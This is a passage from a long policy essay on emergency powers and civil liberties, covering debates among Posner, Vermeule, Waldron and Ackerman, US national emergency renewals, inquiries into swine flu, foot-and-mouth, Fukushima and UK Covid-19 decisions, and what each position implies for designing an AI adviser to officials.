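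Two articles from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticize the thesis. *Libertarian Paranoia Strikes Deep* says the 2005 paper has not improved with age, and the other article objects that the paper offers only two historical examples. That article also says that increased driving after the 2001 attacks, when many Americans were afraid to fly, may have caused more than 1,500 extra road deaths within a year. For comparison, it asks how many people died of fear of the government over the same period.

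The question is a good one for terrorism, and Vermeule's abstract gives no figure that would answer it. In an epidemic the toll could be substantial, since a household that refuses testing out of suspicion endangers its neighbours as well as itself. The mechanism therefore deserves to be taken seriously even if his history is thin. But his conclusion that the best institutions must protect liberty less than the standard account recommends also depends on how common and how harmful the two kinds of panic are, and two examples can't establish that.

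### Whose liberty, and whose safety

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in a 2003 essay that emergency measures often take liberty from some people to make others safer. When a government detains young men of a certain religion or nationality, those men lose their liberty and most of the population gains whatever safety results. Calling this a balance between liberty and security hides a question of fairness, because it suggests that people give up some liberty for their own safety, as travellers do when they take off their shoes at an airport. Waldron added that powers which protect people from terrorists also leave them more exposed to their own state, which makes the gain in safety harder to judge.

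His later essay, *Safety and Security*, discusses how security is distributed and argues that security is more than physical safety. The essay also considers economic loss, people's way of life, fear, and the assurance of being able to enjoy other goods. A chart of deaths prevented would show only part of this.

Both sides can draw on American history. *War Stories* (The American Interest, 2006) argues that the war on terror had been mild by past standards. The federal government locked up more than 120,000 Japanese-Americans during the Second World War, and rounded up fewer than 5,000 people after September 2001. This supports Posner and Vermeule's view that repression doesn't simply build from one crisis to the next. But everyone rounded up after September 2001 was a foreigner, and in both cases the government chose people by origin, which supports Waldron.

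Posner and Vermeule answer the charge that majorities make minorities bear the burden of emergency measures by arguing that a selfish majority could as easily demand too much liberty as too much security. That is true of a curfew, which everybody has to bear, but it is much harder to believe of measures against non-citizens, because a majority has little selfish reason to insist on liberty for people who can't vote. The civil liberties lawyer David Cole has argued that governments start with non-citizens for this reason and later extend the same powers to citizens.

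The fairness objection can also count against the defenders of liberty. Colgate University's *How Does a Country Balance Its National Security With Civil Liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon map of Chicago in which a downtown neighbourhood pleads for extra police powers while the American Civil Liberties Union denounces them from the suburbs. Wealthy suburbanites had little to gain from the powers because there was little violence near them. Similarly, in an epidemic, a lawyer who works from a house with a garden has less to gain from emergency powers than a bus driver who shares a small flat with parents and children.

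At a 40% chance of a severe outbreak, the city's phone tracking would prevent an expected 40 units of harm and impose a burden of 30, so it is worth doing on the total. Now suppose that one neighbourhood with a tenth of the residents bears 24 of the 30, because the police concentrate their enforcement there, and receives a tenth of the benefit, or 4. The neighbourhood would be 20 units worse off, while everybody else together would be 30 better off. An adviser that reports only the totals leaves out the neighbourhood's net loss, which is the fact its councillor most needs.

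People keep returning to the image of a balance between liberty and security even after they have rejected it. Lawfare's *Against a Crude Balance* observes this in arguments over surveillance. Designers of advice tools are likely to do the same, since it is easy to draw liberty and security as two bars side by side.

### How long emergency powers last

The remaining dispute is about whether emergency measures stay temporary. The legal scholar Oren Gross doubts that governments can keep emergencies separate from normal life, because measures that seemed exceptional become the starting point for the next crisis. Bruce Ackerman of Yale expects politicians to respond to each attack with harsher permanent laws. He proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or two and then requiring the legislature to renew the emergency powers every two months or so, first by a simple majority and then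 by 60%, 70% and finally 80%. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, adds that leaders who want to rule by decree are tempted to exploit or invent crises.

Abraham Lincoln took the opposite view in an 1863 letter defending the detention of opponents of the draft. One of the Gifford Lectures treats the letter as a classic statement of the case for emergency suspensions of liberty. Lincoln wrote that he could no more believe Americans would keep wartime restrictions in peacetime than that a man would acquire a taste for emetics while ill and live on them after he recovered. Posner and Vermeule agree, arguing that ratchet theories lack any mechanism that would make emergency policies stick. They also see no evidence for one in the history of American security policy.

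Little writes on the History website that a US Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in force, the oldest being President Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the Act makes every emergency expire after a year by default and gives Congress a procedure for ending one sooner.

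Fifty years after the National Emergencies Act, emergencies outlast their causes more often than before. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. About 50 are still in force, and roughly half of those are more than ten years old. But the list also shows that some kinds of emergency have lasted much longer than others.

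| US national emergency | Declared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina (wage rules) | September 2005 | Revoked after eight weeks |
| H1N1 influenza | October 2009 | Never renewed |
| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Ended by Congress in April 2023 |
| Attacks of 11 September | September 2001 | Renewed every year since |
| Iran (government property) | November 1979 | Still in force in June 2026 |

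Both pandemics and the hurricane ended, and so did the legal emergencies declared for them. Most of the long-lived emergencies are the basis for sanctions on foreign governments, officials or groups. Presidents renew them because American sanctions law requires a declared emergency, and ordinary Americans may never notice them.

The emergency over the 2001 attacks is a harder case for Posner and Vermeule. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) justifies that year's renewal only by stating that the terrorist threat continues. President Trump renewed the emergency again in September 2026, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). A companion order from September 2001, which every later president has also renewed, allows the government to label groups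 as terrorists and take economic action against them.

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that Congress originally meant to be able to cancel an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto, while the president needs only to publish a notice. Courts often decline to review the declaration itself, and a single declaration gives the president nearly 100 statutory powers that have no meaningful conditions of their own. Diamond adds that judges still limit some uses of these powers, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had justified by an emergency. In August, two congressmen proposed that emergencies should lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves them (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen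 and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026).

So the ratchet exists for declarations of emergency, but counting declarations is a poor measure of lost liberty because it gives the same weight to frozen bank accounts in Belarus as to soldiers at the Mexican border. The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers six weeks after the 2001 attacks, comes closer to what the critics fear. Congress set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two, then kept extending those two for years. One of the two was the power to demand business records, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed this in 2013, Congress banned bulk collection in 2015, and the power lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but Congress restricted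 the power only after the public learned how the agency was using it.

Covid-19 laws have a better record, at least in some countries. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its remaining temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022. But England's lockdowns rested mainly on a 1984 public health law, which ministers can still use. In Hungary, the government declared a new state of danger over the war in Ukraine in May 2022, days before the one for Covid-19 ran out. Counting only expired laws would therefore overstate how far both countries gave up emergency powers.

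V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates the world's democracies, scored pandemic measures in more than 140 countries for violations of democratic standards, such as censorship, discrimination and emergency laws with no time limit. It compared the scores with death rates and found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths.

V-Dem's comparison of countries counts against the claim that a government must break democratic rules to save lives, but only moderately. Some governments may have cracked down because their outbreaks were already worse, which would hide any benefit. Other factors could make violations look more effective than they were. A government that censors journalists can also suppress its death count, and many of the violators have young populations, who die of Covid-19 less often, so their death figures would be low whatever they did. A comparison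 of countries at one time can't separate these effects. It also doesn't measure the effects of school closures or lockdowns as such, because a strict lockdown with a proper legal basis and an end date would hardly count as a violation. The city's officials can conclude from V-Dem that censoring the press probably won't help them, but they would need other evidence to decide whether to close the schools.

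### What each position would ask of an AI adviser

Posner and Vermeule argue that judges should defer to the government in emergencies because judges know less and act later. That argument doesn't apply to an AI adviser that has the government's own forecasts, gives its advice before the decision and leaves the choice to the official. They could consistently want an adviser that honestly estimated the loss of liberty, looked for a milder measure with the same effect, and updated its estimates as the threat faded. If the chance of a severe outbreak fell below the threshold before the city acted, the adviser should report that as quickly as it reported the danger. They would object to an adviser that could block a measure or demand reasons from the official.

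Holmes would want a routine that nobody could skip. Before each recommendation, the AI adviser would ask the same few questions about the alternatives, the costs, what would be lost by waiting a week, and what evidence would change the recommendation. Officials would practice using the adviser before any emergency. A second person should also enter the key figures independently, just as a second nurse checks a bag before it is given to a patient, because an adviser that checks its own inputs could miss its own mistakes.

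Vermeule's argument implies that an AI adviser should present harm to liberty and harm from delay in the same size of type and without vivid stories, and that testers should look for exaggeration of either. Waldron's argument implies that the adviser should break down each figure by group to show who is harmed and who becomes safer. That requires data on neighbourhoods, ages and legal status, which a city may not have and could misuse.

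Gross, Ackerman and Cole would want the adviser to state beside every recommendation when the power ends, name the person who must act for it to continue, and flag any power that officials are using for a purpose other than the original one. Recommending sunset clauses goes some way towards this, although the Patriot Act shows that an end date achieves little when legislators don't know how the power is being used.

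One page could cover most of these requests, but they conflict over who should read it. Under Ackerman's scheme, the legislature must be able to see the costs before it votes on renewing emergency powers, so the adviser's output would have to leave the mayor's office. Posner and Vermeule would keep it there, which has a practical advantage, because officials who expect their questions to become public may stop asking awkward ones.

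## What inquiries found after past emergencies

After an emergency, an inquiry often publishes the advice officials received, even when they would rather keep it private. Anyone can then compare what advisers told a government with what the government did and what happened next. Four emergencies have left an unusually full record: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, the evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, and Covid-19 in the United Kingdom. Although no one in these cases relied on a language model, simulations shaped decisions in both British cases, and Japan had built a forecasting system for such an accident but hardly used it.

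### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified the virus as a type that circulates in pigs. Experts at the time believed that a close relative of it had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least half a million Americans. Tests suggested that the virus had infected around 200 other soldiers at the base, most of whom were never seriously ill. Nobody found it spreading outside the base.

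David Sencer, the CDC director, consulted a committee of outside vaccine experts and then recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for every American and offer it before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, after meeting a panel that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the health department by Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a doctor, reconstructs the decision. They found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody had asked for a number. The officials above them were given only words such as "possibility", and the wording grew stronger as it moved up. The health secretary wrote to the White House budget director that, on current projections, the virus would kill a million Americans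 that year. He gave the size of the loss (L in the action threshold) but not its probability (p).

Sencer's memo compared a false alarm with a missed epidemic, saying the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary death and illness. That is reasonable if a false alarm wastes only money, but a vaccine given to tens of millions of healthy people can also injure some of them, and the memo gave no estimate of that harm.

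The memo also combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to inject it, which the government could have made months apart. Manufacturers had to start at once because the vaccine takes months to make, but the government could have stored the doses until a second outbreak appeared. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the expert committee, wanted to know what evidence would make his colleagues stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. They never settled this, so when the southern hemisphere's winter passed without swine flu, no official had agreed in advance to treat that as a reason to reconsider.

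Vaccination against swine flu began in October 1976. By mid-December about 45 million people had been vaccinated, no epidemic had appeared, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December. Epidemiologists later estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 450 cases. That harm would have been small compared with the harm prevented if the vaccine had protected people from a pandemic like that of 1918, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, the Army base where it was found.

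Sencer lost his job in the aftermath. Thirty years later he and a former CDC colleague, Donald Millar, defended the programme, arguing that health officials should overreact rather than underreact when lives are at stake. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a much weaker one for starting to inject it in October, after eight months without a second outbreak.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

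Foot-and-mouth disease seldom kills adult cattle and almost never infects people, but it spreads fast, lowers yields and closes export markets. British vets confirmed an outbreak on 20 February 2001. The government banned livestock movements three days later, by which time dealers had taken infected sheep through markets in several parts of the country. In a 2003 paper, Haydon and colleagues reconstructed which farm had infected which and estimated that a ban on the day of confirmation would have roughly halved the epidemic.

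By late March dozens of farms were reporting new infections each day. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, brought together several teams of modellers, whose simulations indicated that killing the animals on infected farms at the current pace would not be enough. They advised killing the animals on each infected farm within 24 hours and on every adjoining farm within 48, whether or not the neighbours' animals showed signs of disease. The government adopted this policy before the end of the month.

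The epidemic ended that autumn, after the disease had reached 2,026 farms and the government had killed more than six million animals. Officials had roughly two million of these slaughtered to spare them suffering rather than to control the disease, because the movement ban had stranded them without feed or space. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, put the total cost at more than £3 billion for the public sector and more than £5 billion for the private sector.

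The simulations compared policies by the number of farms that would lose their livestock. That measure left out hotels and pubs, which lost visitors because of closed footpaths and pictures of burning carcasses. After government compensation to farmers, tourism had lost far more than agriculture. The simulations also could not measure the effects on people's lives. Mort, Convery and colleagues (2005) studied diaries kept for 18 months by 54 people in and around Cumbria, the worst-hit county. Many described flashbacks, dread of another outbreak and a loss of trust in the authorities. The policy also limited the liberty of people who owned healthy herds next to infected farms, since the state destroyed their property to protect other people's. Some owners fought the policy in court, and in 2002 Parliament widened ministers' powers to slaughter.

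Specialists still disagree about whether the government needed to cull animals on neighbouring farms. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006), argued that the modellers had used poor farm data and that new infections had peaked before the cull of neighbours could take effect. Tildesley and colleagues, in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (2009), simulated the epidemic again and concluded that culling neighbours' animals did reduce the number of farms that lost livestock, even though the farms at lowest risk tended to be culled first. Their study used the same family of models as the original advice, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts those models' assumptions. But the critics rely largely on the shape of the epidemic curve, which could also have been affected by vets culling animals on infected farms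 faster in the same weeks.

### The Fukushima evacuation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. That evening Prime Minister Naoto Kan, advised by the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the plant's owner, ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave, and by the next evening he had extended the order to 20 kilometres. In all, about 150,000 people left their homes, some under orders and others by choice.

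Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for forecasting where radioactive material would drift after an accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cut off measurements of what the plant was releasing, so operators had to run the system on an assumed release. Officials made little use of the results and did not publish any until 23 March. Meanwhile, some residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west, where the heaviest fallout came down. The government's committee of inquiry later thought that even forecasts from an assumed release could have helped people choose which way to go, while the parliamentary commission thought them too unreliable to plan an evacuation by.

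The evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 itself killed people. Japan's parliamentary commission counted at least 60 hospital and nursing home patients who died that month, some after hours on buses without medical care. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) followed nursing home residents in the nearby city of Minamisoma and found that their death rate after the evacuation was 2.7 times the earlier rate. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion and interrupted treatment, though that count also includes people who had to move because of the tsunami.

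Murakami and colleagues (2015) compared these losses with the radiation risk in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* They estimated that residents and staff lost about 11,000 days of life in total because of the hurried evacuation of several homes. If everyone had stayed and received 100 millisieverts, several times the dose that most evacuees would have received in the first year, they would have lost about 5,800 days. A slower evacuation with proper medical transport would have caused a far smaller loss than either.

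This comparison uses doses that scientists worked out afterwards. On 12 March nobody knew how much the reactors would release, and later that month the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case for the prime minister in which people 170 kilometres away might have to leave. Moving healthy families out quickly was therefore easy to justify. The case for moving frail patients was weak even with what officials knew at the time. Radiation at these doses harms people mainly through cancers that take years to develop, so it matters less to a bedridden patient of 90, whom a long bus journey without a nurse can kill within a day. In the formula for the action threshold, C was much higher for the patients than for their neighbours and L was lower, so their threshold was far higher, but officials used the same evacuation zone for everybody.

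### Covid-19 in the UK: advice without a price

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, published the report of its second module, on decisions by the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett 2025) describes a lopsided system of advice. Ministers received scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of mostly unpaid experts. Neither SAGE nor its modelling subgroup was responsible for considering the economic effects of infections or restrictions. The government never set up an equivalent panel of economists and relied on the Treasury, which had no model of a pandemic's economic effects when the virus arrived.

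Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that her department had modelled the effects of individual measures, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. It had no estimate of the jobs or output that would be lost in a full lockdown, or of the harm from not locking down. The Treasury thought such estimates were impossible, partly because it could not establish what would have happened without a lockdown. People stay away from shops and restaurants when a dangerous virus is spreading, whatever the law requires, so the economy would have suffered anyway.

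That is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't justify giving no estimate. The Treasury did not draw on SAGE's behavioural scientists, who studied how people would react. A wide range of estimates would also have been useful, because ministers could have checked whether any figure in it would change their decision. In June 2020 officials considered creating an economic counterpart to SAGE, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. Hallett concludes that this confidence was misplaced.

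The gap mattered most in September 2020, when ministers were considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the rise in infections. A Treasury briefing for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called the economic impact "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but contained no analysis of the economic impact of not having a circuit breaker. England did not have one, and entered a longer national lockdown on 5 November. A week before that, Prime Minister Boris Johnson wrote on a strategy paper that he still wanted to see "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

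Colleagues cannot easily challenge a private briefing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *27 November 2025* (2025) transcribes a hearing in which Hallett asked Robert Harrison, who had worked in the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, whether ministers might oppose a proposal on a basis nobody else knew of or could test. Harrison agreed that this was a risk.

In January 2021 departments received a simplified "toy model" of the epidemic, meant to teach officials how infectious disease behaves. The Treasury altered it, and two scientific advisers worried that officials would use the altered version to make decisions. One of them, Angela McLean, wrote that she had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to "hack a simple, sensible model". Officials could even more easily use a general chatbot for a purpose its makers never tested.

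The other three governments did slightly more to bring in economic and social advice. In April 2020 Scotland began sorting its advice into four harms: direct harm from the virus, other harm to health, harm to society and harm to the economy. But Elizabeth Lloyd, chief of staff to Scotland's first minister, recalled that the teams working on Covid and on the economy did not always appear to hear each other. Wales formed a socio-economic group in July 2020, which looked mainly at medium- and long-term effects and could not fully quantify the costs and benefits of restrictions. Northern Ireland had no formal structure for economic advice. Hallett found little evidence that substantive economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations.

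The public could see even less. SAGE eventually published its minutes and papers, but the government did not publish its economic advice. This may have given people the mistaken impression that ministers were acting on science alone. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish both the scientific and the economic advice. The UK Government (2026) replied to this and 18 other recommendations in March.

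### Harm to patients, care home residents and children

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* states that when the four governments entered the first lockdown, none had a strategy for when or how to leave it. Alexander had asked the same question about the swine flu vaccine, and nobody had answered it then either. The summary also concludes that governments did not adequately consider harm to vulnerable and disadvantaged people, although they could have foreseen it. The slogan "Stay at Home" was simple and people obeyed it, but it risked discouraging those who needed medical treatment from leaving the house.

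Care homes show how officials focused on one overriding aim can overlook other harms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* in October 2026. Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)* quotes the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, as calling adult social care "something of an afterthought" beside the mantra of protecting the NHS. According to *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026), restrictions on visits did "immense" harm. Many residents had only a year or two left to live, so a few months without their families took up much of their remaining time, a loss that a count of infections prevented would leave out.

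School closures are the long-run cost with the most evidence so far. In her statement on the publication of the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said the governments had not seriously enough scrutinised how closing schools would affect children's education and health. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) measured the effect in the Netherlands, where primary schools closed for only about eight weeks and most homes had good internet connections. Pupils fell behind by about a fifth of a school year, and the loss was up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated an average loss of about 35% of a year's normal learning. In England, the share of pupils who missed at least a tenth of their lessons rose from 11% in 2018/19 to 22.5% in 2021/22, and was still 20% in 2023/24.

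School closures probably do not explain all of the fall in pupils' test scores. Sweden kept its schools for younger children mostly open, and Hallin and colleagues (2022) found no loss in reading among its primary pupils. Yet Swedish 15-year-olds scored about 21 points lower in mathematics in the international PISA tests in 2022 than in 2018, while the average fall across richer countries was about 15 points. Illness, staff shortages and older trends must have played some part. The effect on pupils' adult earnings will take decades to measure.

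Officials in March 2020 had none of these results, but they had some evidence about lost schooling. Jaume and Willén (2019) had studied decades of teacher strikes in Argentina and found that men who lived through an average number of strike days in primary school earned about 3% less as adults, and women about 2% less. A strike is a poor match for a pandemic closure with online lessons, but these figures would still have given ministers a better estimate than zero for a cost they knew was coming.

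### The disputed 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's harshest criticism is that the four governments acted too late. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". By then the governments knew that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave.

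Knock and colleagues produced the estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* by fitting a model to England's first wave and then changing the timing of the lockdown in the model.

| Start of the first lockdown in England | Estimated deaths to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
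| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

If the actual toll was 48,600, the interval for an earlier lockdown is about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. Arnold and colleagues estimated 34,000, using a simpler model and an earlier end date. Both teams conclude that locking down a week earlier would have made a large difference, though both assume that the early growth would have responded to the same measures in the same way.

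In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the figure. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticises the executive summary for writing that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. It also points out that the summary attributed the 23,000 to an earlier compulsory lockdown, whereas Neil Ferguson, whose evidence the Inquiry had used, confirmed that the modellers had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier too. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepts that "established" was too definitive but maintains that Hallett's finding rests on all the evidence she heard, not on one model.

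The uncertainty disappeared as the documents got shorter. The full report, about 800 pages long, said that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. Hallett's statement used "the evidence suggests", the In Brief version "modelling shows", and the executive summary "established". Summarising tends to remove qualifications even when nobody intends to mislead, and it is one of the main things officials ask language models to do.

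Critics also attacked the substance. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. In UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton called the estimate of 23,000 lives "simply not credible". He cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average, and work by the statistician Simon Wood suggesting that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown. He adds that Sweden, which did not lock down, had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe, and that Hallett never weighs the harms of lockdown against the benefits.

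The regulator's correction changes how much these objections prove. If Wood is right, people's own caution and the voluntary measures had turned the epidemic before 23 March. Those measures would presumably also have worked a week earlier, so most of the 23,000 estimate might still hold, but it would support early advice rather than early compulsion. Hallett herself says that earlier voluntary restrictions might conceivably have made the lockdown unnecessary. The modellers shifted the voluntary and compulsory measures together, so their figure cannot show how many of the lives depended on the compulsory ones, which took away the most liberty. The invented city's single curve for closed schools and tracked phones had the same problem.

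The Inquiry rejects the claim that the lockdown itself was a mistake. By mid-March all four governments had clear advice that unchecked growth would cause an unacceptable loss of life, and Hallett argues that no government with a duty to preserve life could have ignored it. She thinks they had no choice by then, but only because they had wasted the preceding weeks. She also says that the Inquiry does not advocate national lockdowns. Paton calls this a contradiction, but someone can consistently believe that lockdowns are very harmful and that early action is the best way to avoid them.

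Paton's criticism of how the inquiry weighed harms is stronger. The second module faults the Treasury for not estimating the costs of locking down or of not locking down, then judges the timing of the lockdown without those estimates. When infections double every three days, the threat may well outweigh any plausible cost, but readers should be able to see by how much. The 23,000 is also not a net figure for the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

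### Whether showing the costs causes delay

In all four emergencies officials lacked information about some of the costs of acting, and in at least two they also lacked information about the cost of waiting. Hallett's account raises an objection to telling them more about the costs of acting. Britain's governments were already too slow, and more figures on lost schooling, liberty and output would have given hesitant ministers more reasons to wait. The circuit breaker is the best evidence for this. The Treasury gave the chancellor a frightening estimate of its cost to use in resisting it, and it was never introduced.

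But that briefing left out the economic cost of rising infections, which also led to a longer lockdown six weeks later. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* argues that the Treasury's failure to think through such trade-offs probably contributed to the late first lockdown, which then had to last longer. Models that combine epidemiology and economics can represent this feedback, but the Treasury did not have one. In the "lost month" of February, ministers delayed even though nobody had shown them an estimate of what a lockdown would cost, because they underestimated how far the virus had spread.

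A government can also foresee a cost and still act quickly. A closing submission in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *18 December 2025* (2025) transcript defends the business loans and other support schemes of 2020. It argues that officials knew the risk of fraud in advance and accepted it because they judged that the greatest danger was not acting quickly. This is the defence's own account, and fraud against the Treasury is easier to accept than harm to children. Still, it describes the kind of decision that advisers should want, in which officials state a known cost beforehand and choose to bear it.

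Scotland used its four-harms framework to look at the costs of restrictions more systematically than England did. In the autumn of 2020 it brought in strict local measures quickly, cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown. Scotland differs from England in many other ways, and it also locked down again in the new year, so this is weak evidence that setting out the costs helps a government act faster. It does count against the view that setting them out must slow a government down.

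Officials can just as easily overlook the health costs of a measure meant to protect the economy. In August 2020 the Treasury's Eat Out to Help Out scheme subsidised restaurant meals to save jobs. The BBC reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, called it "eat out to help out the virus" and that the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, thought it highly likely to have fuelled deaths. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, maintains that it prevented devastating job losses and did not cause the second wave. An AI adviser that required a list of costs only for restrictions would not have required one for this scheme.

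### Hindsight and the missing comparison

People who know how an event turned out find it hard to judge how likely that outcome was. Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. He gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those students rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they had not known it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect on a question much like an inquiry's. Participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a flood precaution, which was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%. About a quarter of those who had only the evidence available beforehand thought the city should pay. Of those who also learned that the flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent.

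Hindsight bias can favour inaction, as it did when swine flu failed to appear and vaccinating the country looked foolish, even though an expert who had put the chance of an epidemic at 20% would have expected none four times out of five. It can also favour action, as it did after Covid-19, when waiting looked foolish. In its closing submissions to the Covid-19 Inquiry, GO-Science, the British government's science office, warned that retrospective reviews tend to compress the timeline and apply later knowledge to early decisions, for example on face coverings. It would prefer inquiries to ask whether a decision would have been better with better data or testing capacity. This is a reasonable request, though GO-Science's own advice was under examination.

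Careful investigators can reduce hindsight bias by working only from dated documents, but they cannot observe what would have happened if officials had decided differently. Hallett had to rely on a model for her comparison, and Tildesley and colleagues had to simulate the foot-and-mouth epidemic to estimate what would have happened if the government had not culled animals on neighbouring farms. For Fukushima, Murakami and colleagues had to estimate what radiation would have done to evacuees if they had stayed. The Treasury's excuse for having no estimate in 2020 was that it couldn't identify the alternative, and the inquiry that criticised it faced the same problem.

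Governments also choose which emergencies to investigate, and they usually pick the ones that went visibly wrong. An official who stopped an outbreak by closing a school promptly will not face an inquiry, and neither will one who closed a school unnecessarily if only a few hundred families noticed. Four cases chosen this way can show that officials lost sight of a cost, and sometimes why, but not how often this happens or whether officials generally act too early or too late.

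An AI adviser could make the next inquiry easier by saving the advice it gave officials, including the range of probabilities, the costs it counted, the costs it had no figure for and the evidence that would have changed its advice. Investigators could then judge the decision by the information it was based on. If Sencer's committee had kept such a record in March 1976, it would have included the 2% and 20% estimates, and perhaps an answer to Alexander's question.

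## Experiments on fear, time pressure and neglected costs

An inquiry can establish that officials lost sight of a cost, but it cannot test whether calmer ministers would have chosen differently in March 2020. Psychologists and economists study similar questions on a small scale. They frighten one group of people, hurry them or remind them of a cost, then compare their choices with those of a group left alone. Most participants have been students or members of the public who were not responsible for a city, and in many studies nobody was afraid.

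Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the dread people feel while choosing from the feelings they expect to have once they know the outcome. Someone who imagines an electric shock while filling in a questionnaire may feel very little of the dread that a health director with full wards feels.

### Ignoring the odds

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful electric shock. The median offer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 loss, the median offers were $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls this pattern *probability neglect*, tested it by asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in 100,000 for some students and one in a million for others. This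 tenfold difference changed their offers by much less than tenfold, and the change was smallest when the description of the cancer was gruesome.

An official who behaved like the students would close nearly as many schools and track nearly as many phones to avert a 1% chance of a severe outbreak as to avert a 99% chance, although the expected loss from the 99% chance is 99 times as large.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome by offering 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when it was only 1% likely, 70% did. A later replication with 7,218 participants found 51% and 47% respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment. Other researchers have found that people attend less to probabilities when choosing between drugs with unpleasant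 side effects than when choosing between sums of money. So probability neglect has better support for dreaded outcomes than for attractive ones, though most of that support comes from studies in which members of the public imagined harm. That is still reason enough for an AI adviser to give the probability of any worst case it presents, which the American health secretary did not do over swine flu in 1976.

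### Fear and anger after 11 September 2001

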